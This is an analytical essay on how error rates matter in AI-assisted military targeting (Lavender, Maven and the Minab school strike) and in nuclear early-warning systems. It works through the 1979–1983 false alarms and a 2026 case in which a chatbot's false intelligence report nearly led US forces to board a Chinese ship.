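Most of what is publicly known about Lavender, an Israeli program for identifying militants in Gaza, comes from six anonymous intelligence officers interviewed for *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. By their account, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Suspicious signs included frequent changes of phone and sharing a messaging group with a known militant. The army set a cut-off, and people who scored above it became potential targets. According to +972, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

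About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They judged that about 90% were affiliated with the militant groups, and the army then approved Lavender for general use. One officer said that from then on he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Officers knew of people Lavender had wrongly flagged, including police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

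The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute may be less about the software than about how thoroughly people checked its output. Several officers gave a detailed account, but nobody has published the sample or the instructions given to reviewers, so the 10% error rate and the 20-second reviews remain allegations.

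### What a 10% error rate means

If the sample's 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. With a sample of 300 names, the 95% confidence interval would be about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people.

The quality of the check is a bigger worry than the sample size. Staff could compare Lavender's outputs only with other intelligence, so a mistake common to both would have passed as correct. One officer also complained that Lavender's training data included some civil-defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the staff used the same loose definition of an operative, they would have missed those errors too.

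The error rate also depends on the cut-off, which the officers said the army moved. If the army had lowered it to add 10,000 names, and 40% of those were wrong, the longer list would contain 7,700 errors in 47,000 names, or 16%. The error rate measured in the original sample would not reflect this increase.

An officer approving a strike needs to know how often a name on Lavender's list is wrong, just as a Patriot officer needs the error rate per engagement. Dividing the errors by everyone Lavender scored would give a far lower rate. The 3,700 people wrongly marked are about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents, so by that measure the software would have been right about more than 99% of them.

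Putting a wrong name on the list is also a different error from killing a civilian. Someone listed by mistake might never be attacked, while a strike on a real militant can kill his family and neighbours. The officers said the army often bombed people in their homes and, early in the war, accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

Suppose 100 strikes on people from the list each kill the named person and five civilian bystanders (an invented number). If ten of the named people are also civilians, the strikes kill 510 civilians. Software that kept every wrong name off the list would prevent ten strikes and 60 of those deaths. The other 450 would still occur, in strikes on people Lavender had identified correctly. Lavender's error rate is therefore a poor measure of how many civilians the bombing killed.

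### The school in Minab

The error in Iran was different because nobody has suggested that planners knew of it and accepted it in advance. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, including around 120 schoolchildren, according to Iranian figures cited in AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian state media reported at least 168 deaths, and there has been no final count.

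The United States has come close to admitting responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made", as Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. The Pentagon has not published its investigation.

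A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in a September report that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That finding rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack next door. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the building for military purposes, and it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking recklessly without proper verification. The White House and State Department rejected the report, and American officials had not answered the mission's requests for information.

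The reason for the mistake is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that its site had once been part of their base. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that Central Command had set the coordinates using old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The UN mission gave a slightly different account, in which the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both could be true, but the first implies that a database entry was out of date, and the second that nobody confirmed a new report.

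Planners could have discovered the school. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The database entry had apparently been wrong for about a decade, but it did no harm until somebody relied on it.

*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cites CNN's sources as saying that databases flagged some intelligence on Iranian targets as badly out of date, and that senior commanders went ahead for "expediency". If so, the warning system worked and the commanders overrode it. The same sources said the military had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review afterwards. An American official replied that an independent investigation had replaced it.

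### What Maven contributed

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program that staff can use to plan strikes. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. More than 1,000 targets were struck with its help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

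These facts don't establish that Maven chose the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the analysts who made the target lists. Central Command had built its list of fixed Iranian targets over decades, and the Minab compound was probably on it before Maven existed. Human reviewers were supposed to recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. They could also have requested a software comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether they did.

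Maven could still have contributed without choosing the target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets, so it may have moved the compound up the list. It may also have encouraged commanders to attack more targets than their staff could check. Neither possibility has been proved, and the investigation most likely to provide an answer has not been published.

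The number of targets is a poor excuse for not checking them. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours of work, which about 40 analysts could finish in a 12-hour shift. Finding 40 people with the right skills at the start of a war might be hard, but it doesn't sound impossible for the US military.

The 1,000 targets don't give an error rate either. One known mistake in 1,000 would be 0.1%, a hundredth of Lavender's reported rate, but that figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate because nobody has published a check of the other targets. The total also seems to include Israeli strikes, and the UN mission blamed the United States for another strike that day, which killed 22 civilians at a sports centre in Lamerd. Central Command denies carrying out that strike.

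A careful audit like the one reported for Lavender might still have missed the school. If one target on a list of 1,000 is wrong, a random check of 300 has a 70% chance of missing it. Sampling can measure how often common errors occur, but somebody has to check every target to be sure of finding a single error like the school.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are old, and they measure how well it recognises objects such as vehicles in images, which is a different task from noticing that part of a naval base has become a school. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, so its error rate was about two and a half times theirs. In bad conditions such as poor weather, it correctly identified fewer than 30%.

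In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian. The military also added more public information and tightened the review of planned targets before a strike. But Maven still can't correct the official intelligence databases, so a wrong entry could remain even after the software flags it. Analysts would have to act on the warning, and in February commanders reportedly ignored warnings they already had.

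### What the laws of war require

Three rules govern mistakes of this kind. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. *Precaution* requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.

A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, states these rules most fully. The United States and Israel never joined it, although both accept the basic rules as customary law. The treaty requires attackers in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school is not in military use. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

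None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate. Lawyers judge a commander's decision by the information reasonably available at the time, not by the result alone, so an honest mistake after proper checks can be lawful even if it kills many people. Using a targeting system that is right 99.9% of the time doesn't excuse a failure to check the particular target, and an attack without that check can still be unlawful. If Lavender's users knew that one name in ten was wrong and had time to look further, it is hard to see how a 20-second check could count as every feasible precaution.

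An unlawful attack is a war crime only if the attacker wilfully directed it at civilians or launched it indiscriminately, as the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains. The UN mission counted recklessness as wilful. The Pentagon has taken a narrower view in the past. In 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people when it attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that its crew had mistaken for a Taliban-held building. The military disciplined 16 personnel but said the attack was not a war crime, because the errors were unintentional.

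American procedures do put numbers on civilian harm. Under a public 2009 instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, planners must first identify the target with "reasonable certainty", a standard with no set percentage. They then estimate the danger to nearby civilians through up to five levels of analysis. The more deaths they expect, the more senior the officer who must approve the strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary had to approve a strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians, but this threshold did not limit how many mistakes were allowed.

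The two steps are also vulnerable to another common-cause failure, because both can rest on the same false belief. Planners who believe that a school is a naval building will count few or no civilians inside it, and their low estimate of civilian deaths will seem to confirm that the strike is safe.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, also sets no maximum error rate. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to *unintended engagements*, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

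The directive would probably not have prevented the Minab strike, because it covers weapons, and Maven is used to advise the people who use them. The missiles also seem to have hit the building that the planners chose, so they may have worked perfectly. A missile that never causes an unintended engagement can still destroy a school if someone gives it the wrong coordinates.

After the strike on the school in Minab, the United States changed its procedures but continued the air campaign and kept using Maven, which had more than 100,000 users by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). More than 120 Democratic members of Congress had demanded answers about the strike and the use of AI. The administration was evidently willing to accept the risk of further mistakes, but neither that willingness nor a low error rate across all 13,000 targets would make the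 strike lawful.

### How people judge errors by autonomous weapons

In a 28-country Ipsos survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, about six in ten respondents opposed weapons that choose their own targets. Opponents were more likely to object that machines should not be allowed to kill than to worry about technical failures. If that is their real reason, a lower error rate should change few of their minds.

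Experiments test this better, because researchers can change what people are told about the weapon and see whether their answers change. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka did this with a large sample of Americans in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, published in *Security Studies*. They examined three possible reasons for opposing autonomous weapons: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that nobody would be clearly responsible for the harm, and that being killed by a machine violates human dignity.

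Support depended significantly on whether people believed the autonomous weapon was more or less error-prone than one operated by a human. There was less evidence that concerns about dignity drove opposition. So at least some of the opposition depends on the risk of error, and many people seem to compare weapons with humans, as they do with cars. Unlike the surveys about cars, the experiment doesn't establish how much safer than a human the machine would have to be, or any error rate that most people would accept.

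The survey also concerned weapons that attack without further human approval. Lavender and Maven leave the decision to a person, at least formally, and people may be more forgiving of software that only gives advice. Respondents also judged an imaginary strike on somebody else. Surveying Americans can help predict whether American voters would support a weapon, but it can't show whether people living near the target would accept the same risk.

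### Whether AI could reduce civilian deaths

The mistake at Minab is one of the better arguments for using more AI in targeting. Albergotti argues that software would have been unlikely to make it, because software can search far more information than human analysts. An internet search or a closer look at satellite images might have revealed the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against services such as Google Maps will flag similar anomalies for human review. Such software wouldn't need to choose targets, and most of its false alarms would only take up some of an analyst's time.

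In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the research organisation CNA examined how past operations had harmed civilians and proposed software to address the causes. The software could warn that civilians had entered the target area, or that the scene had changed since planners estimated the danger. It could also recognise protected symbols, such as the red cross on a hospital, or detect that a crew had confused one building or vehicle with another. These proposals are sensible and show where AI might help, but they are not evidence that it has saved lives.

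Another argument for AI targeting is that software doesn't get tired, frightened or vengeful. One Israeli officer told the Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He could be right about the soldier, but people still decided how many civilian deaths to accept and how long to spend reviewing each name, so the software didn't remove their anger from the process.

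In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the US military introduced Maven, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, shortly before the Pentagon set up Maven, and that alone could have led to more civilian deaths. Still, anyone who says that AI has already made targeting safer should be able to point to a campaign other than Somalia where it did.

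An increase in the number of strikes could cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If one strike in 100 hits the wrong target, 1,000 strikes produce ten mistakes. If software halved that error rate but commanders used it to carry out 13,000 strikes, there would be 65 mistakes. Commanders might instead use the time they save to check each target more carefully, which could reduce both the error rate and the number of mistakes.

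The claim can be tested, at least for target checks like the ones added in September. The Pentagon could give Maven a few hundred old database entries for military buildings, including some that have since become schools or clinics. It could then count how many of the converted buildings Maven flags, how many military buildings it flags by mistake, and how well human analysts do on the same entries. The Pentagon does not appear to have published such a test.

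## False alarms of nuclear attack from 1979 to 1983

Nobody can test a nuclear warning system on real nuclear attacks the way the Pentagon could test Maven on buildings that have become schools. But these systems have produced many false alarms, and three of the best documented happened within four years. These alarms came from ordinary software, a cheap chip and a new satellite, so they give some idea of how reliable nuclear warning was before anyone proposed adding AI to it.

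### How often the American system raised an alarm

The United States watched for missiles mainly with infrared satellites, which detected the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars, which detected the missile itself some minutes later. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. One was at the Pentagon and another belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts, which could compare it with NORAD's conclusions.

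When something needed checking, duty officers at the four posts held a *missile display conference*. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater, who had investigated the system, reported how often each type of conference had happened.

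| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 3,703 routine conferences followed up something a sensor had detected or a change in the sensors' setup, so it would be wrong to call them false alarms. The 147 conferences about possible threats are a better count of false alarms. They come to nearly two a week, and none of the threats was an attack.

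The first threat assessment conference, on 3 October 1979, began when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, joined the call at 4 a.m. He wrote in a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), that he had heard NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted moment of impact passed.

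The conference on 15 March 1980 is a harder case because the missiles were real. The Soviet Union had launched four from near the Kuril Islands during troop training, and one looked at first as if it might land in the United States. Comparing satellite and radar data would only have confirmed the launch, so officers had to rule out an attack another way. The other two conferences followed computer errors in November 1979 and June 1980.

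*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, lists five threat assessment conferences because it includes one on 6 June 1980. The senators' count of four is probably right, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

Neither count measures the computers' error rate. NORAD told the senators that faulty equipment might send out false data two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such faults before June 1980.

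### November 1979: a test attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack that NORAD was using to test its computers appeared on the live warning display. The system automatically sent it to the other command posts. Their screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion because test software had somehow transferred its data to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

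The fake attack was designed to imitate a real one, so it was hard to spot from NORAD's display alone, but sensor data showed that it was false. According to a report by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within 60 seconds. For example, the display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, while working radars detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, apparently counting until NORAD's formal assessment.

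By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown told President Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told the former CIA director Robert Gates that he was a minute away from waking Carter when a third caller told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates's account is second-hand, and its figure of 2,200 missiles doesn't match the 1,400 on the screens.

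Brown also told Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, simulated data again went out as real during tests at a new radar site, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). Officers caught the error at once. NORAD eventually moved its software testing to a separate centre, at a cost of $16 million.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

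To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first false display, and that six minutes later the Pentagon's screen began showing 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

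Hart and Goldwater list three signs of the error. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Officers realised within minutes that the data was false, but the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first display. The Pentagon's duty officer had called the conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling it also set off the standard preparations for an attack, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

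NORAD's own screens never showed the false missiles, because the faulty chip was downstream of the computers that analysed the sensor data. Nobody at NORAD could see what the system was sending to everyone else.

Engineers then installed a program to block the same error. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the error got through anyway, and SAC started its engines a second time. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

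The later fixes were better. NORAD stopped testing its communication lines with messages that looked like attack warnings, and it added software to confirm that each outgoing message matched the data behind it. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting crews. None of these simple checks required AI, and Andrews and Scharre both favoured them in the 2025 debate.

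### September 1983: Petrov's five missiles

The Soviet false alarm began with an error in the sensor itself. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. A siren went off, and the computer reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. It rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

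The likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana were in line at the time. The satellite viewed the field at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb background light. Near the equinox, however, that angle allowed high clouds to reflect sunlight straight into the sensor. Scharre expects AI to fail in situations its designers didn't foresee, but conventional software evidently can too.

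Petrov doubted the alert because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and he knew the system had flaws. Other operators watching the American missile forces also told him they had registered nothing. He was also suspicious of how easily the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

Petrov decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, that the alarm was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, but he was sure only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. He later put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50. Ground radars were more reliable than satellites, but they gave about 15 minutes' warning while satellites could give 30, so Petrov had to decide before radar could have provided much evidence.

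Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than five missiles would have failed in November 1979, when the false alarm showed a full-scale attack. It could also have failed against a small real strike aimed at the Soviet leadership. He was right, but his rule would be unsafe to write into a manual or a program.

It is also doubtful that he prevented a war. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, a recent commentary on military AI, repeat the common view that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had confirmed the alarm. Podvig disagrees, arguing on his site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. A warning could have led at most to a preliminary command that readied the forces to fire, and no missiles would have launched until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. The alarm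 also went automatically to at least three higher levels of command, where people could have recognised it as false.

Podvig knows the Soviet system well, and his account seems more convincing than the popular one. But he admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack. The case is good evidence for Scharre's claim that a person can notice what a computer misses, but weaker evidence that Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war.

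### Whether safeguards or luck prevented a war

Nuclear warning systems have therefore never met a standard of zero errors. None of their errors has led to the launch of a nuclear weapon, but people disagree about how much of this is due to the safeguards.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown thought most of the warning system had worked. After the 1979 false alarm, he told President Carter that "the systems worked as designed", because separate paths from the sensors had let people override the computer's mistake. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater agreed. They concluded that the June 1980 false alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, since starting bomber engines is a precaution and an attack would require many further steps, all under senior control.

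According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work on these alarms, Scott Sagan was much less reassured. He argued that the same faults could have been far more dangerous at another time, such as during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also thought that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed.

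The timing of events in 1980 gives some support to his worry about coincidences. The simulated data went out on 5 and 6 March, only nine days before the real Soviet launches. If the two had coincided, the sensors would have detected real launches, and officers might have taken longer to see that the simulated data was false. Low tension also helped in 1979 by making officers sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

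Sagan's charge of complacency fits some officials better than others. Brown privately told Carter in June 1980 that the situation was "very serious" and that he had less confidence in the computers, but he also wanted the repairs made with as little publicity as possible. GAO (1985) testified to Congress that the earlier false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and it found that false events had not stopped.

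Four threat assessment conferences ended without a launch, but that alone can't settle the argument. If each had carried a 50% chance of causing a launch, all four would still have ended safely about 6% of the time (0.5^4). The better evidence for Brown's side is that there was a clear reason for the check to work, since the faults were in NORAD's computers and communications, while the satellites and radars were working normally and detected nothing. That evidence covers computer faults that occur when the sensors detect nothing, but Sagan was worried about days when the sensors do detect something.

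### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

Even an excellent warning system would raise mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a hypothetical system examines 100 suspicious events a year and correctly judges 99.9% of both attacks and harmless events, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year. In 10,000 years, the system would raise about 1,000 false alarms from a million harmless events. It would probably also detect all of the roughly ten real attacks, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

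If the system judged only one event a year, it would raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 years, and half of its alarms would be real. The figure of 100 events a year is close to the actual rate in the senators' counts, which was 98 possible threats a year.

In a crisis, people should trust an alarm from the same system more. If the yearly chance of attack rose to one in ten, about half of the alarms would be real. Officers who had learned in quieter years to expect a false alarm would then be right only about half the time, down from 99%.

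Because most alarms are false, it is also easy to overrate people who dismiss them. On the original numbers, an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time but would miss every attack. Petrov and the American officers gave better reasons for their decisions, but we can't tell from their record whether they would have recognised a real attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one.

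If officers acted only when a second, independent sensor with the same error rate agreed with the first, false alarms would fall from one every ten years to one every 10,000 years, and about 90% of alarms would be real. The system would miss about two attacks in 1,000 instead of one. These figures hold only if the two sensors don't share a fault.

### The price of fewer false alarms

Designers can also reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the system raises an alarm. The table shows how this might work for a single detector, again with invented numbers. It assumes 100 events a year and a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of attack.

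| Evidence required | False alarms | Attacks missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Strong | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10 | 47% |

A warning system that requires strong evidence raises one-thousandth as many false alarms as one that accepts weak evidence, but it misses one attack in ten. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between sensitivity and irrelevant detections "a continuing problem".

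This is another form of the always/never requirement. Waiting for strong evidence of an attack helps meet the "never" part, but the "always" part is a reason to act on weak evidence, because bombers destroyed on the runway can't respond to any order. Only a better detector could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

Countries reduce the conflict by requiring stronger evidence for more drastic actions. SAC started engines on data it knew to be ambiguous because crews could easily switch them off, while a nuclear strike needed many more steps. The Soviet plan in Podvig's account required actual explosions, the strongest evidence possible, before any launch. This rules out a launch caused by a false warning alone, but it lets the enemy strike first and works only if enough weapons survive.

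Even minor precautions carry risks. After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and begin one of their own. An unnamed American official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The researcher Bruce Blair thought American safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when planners adopted an option to launch while an attack was still under way.

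AI might improve the detector. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) accept in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that automation could help operators identify threats faster, though they share the worries about novel situations and automation bias that Scharre raised in the debate. Software can learn to tell a missile from something else, because countries test missiles often and years of false alarms have produced records of clouds, sunlight and falling rocket parts. But it has no such examples for telling a training launch from the start of a nuclear war.

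### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the annual probability that the United States or Russia will mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what it believes is a counterattack. The median estimate is about 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%.

The model uses a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For a false alarm to cause a war, it has to get past each level of review, and then leaders have to decide to launch. The model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they arrive at random at some average rate. Multiplying that rate by the chance that each later safeguard fails gives the yearly rate of accidental war.

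The senators' counts work out to about 98 possible threats a year, of which four in 147 reached a threat assessment conference, or about 2.7 conferences a year. Calculating the risk of war from this also requires the chance that one of these conferences leads to a missile attack conference and the chance that leaders then launch. Nobody has observed either event, so both chances are guesses. If both are 10%, the risk of war is 2.7% a year, and if both are 1%, it is 0.027%. These percentages are invented, but the results cover most of the published range.

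The earlier steps are also uncertain. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler explains that little public data exists on how often the American conferences, or their Soviet and Russian equivalents, took place. The three also cite a Norwegian rocket launch in 1995 as a sign that the danger outlasted the Cold War. According to RAND, the United States does not appear to have a consistent method of its own for assessing this risk.

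Over 50 years, a yearly risk of 0.02%, the low end of the range, adds up to a 1% chance of accidental nuclear war. A yearly risk of 0.9% adds up to 36%, and 7%, the high end, adds up to 97%. The high end looks too high. Barrett and colleagues assumed that similar warning systems had been in use for about 37 years, and at 7% a year the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been only 7%.

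The model can still be useful for comparing policies. According to the model, keeping forces on lower alert part of the time would reduce the risk of accidental war. But GCRI (2020), the researchers' institute, cautioned against recommending this without also assessing the effect on deliberate war, since a force on lower alert may be a more tempting target.

Nobody could confirm from experience that such a policy, or a new AI system, had made accidental war less likely. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 330 years with the same warning systems and no accidental war to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below even 0.9% a year.

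## The false AI report about a Chinese ship in 2026

The estimates by Barrett and colleagues cover only accidental nuclear wars that start when a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening. Dangerous errors can also arise outside warning systems. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran, because an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

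### What CNN's sources described

Lillis and Cohen (2026) based *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* on four unnamed sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando units, had written that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the result circulated within the military.

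Commanders believed the report and began planning to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, according to the CNN article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of those two and another source said that military planes were already in the air. Only just before the operation did officials look into the report more closely and find that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. The military then called the operation off. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

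### What nobody has explained

Several important details are missing:

- How the chatbot went wrong. It may have invented a fact, misread a real document or drawn a bad conclusion from accurate information, and the analyst may have asked a leading question. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*.
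- How officials caught the error. They may have been following a required procedure, or somebody may just have had doubts. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but this looks like a misreading of CNN, which credits officials with checking the analyst's work.
- How close the boarding came. "Preparing to board" could mean minutes away or a day away. The published accounts don't explain what the planes were doing or whether anyone had given a final order.
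- What the ship was carrying, and where. CNN couldn't find out what the cargo was. 看看新闻's *美军被AI假情报误导险突袭中国船* (2026), a Chinese video report, has the supposed nuclear parts going to Iran, but CNN did not specify a destination, according to the AFP story in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not reply to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately answer AFP. The US government appears not to have responded officially since. Feng's article, in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quotes two Chinese experts but no Chinese official. President Xi was due in Washington six days after CNN published its story, which may have encouraged both governments to stay quiet.

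The account therefore depends on four people whom nobody outside CNN can question. Many outlets repeated CNN's story, but that adds no independent confirmation. The boarding party and the planes each have two sources, which is reasonable support, but the claim about nearly starting a war is one person's opinion.

### Where an error travels

Breaking Defense's ranking runs from a car crash to a mistaken airstrike to a nuclear response. Misidentifying a ship's cargo from documents would normally rank below all three, because it usually wastes some time and a colleague may notice before anyone acts. In this case, that kind of mistake nearly led to a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

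The ranking works fairly well for machines that do harm directly. A robotaxi can injure only the people near it, and a drone can't hit anything beyond its range. Distance doesn't limit the harm from a false report, which depends on when someone spots the error. If the analyst spots it, there is almost no harm. If officials spot it after the planes take off, they have wasted some fuel and staff time. If nobody spots it before armed troops board the ship, people may die.

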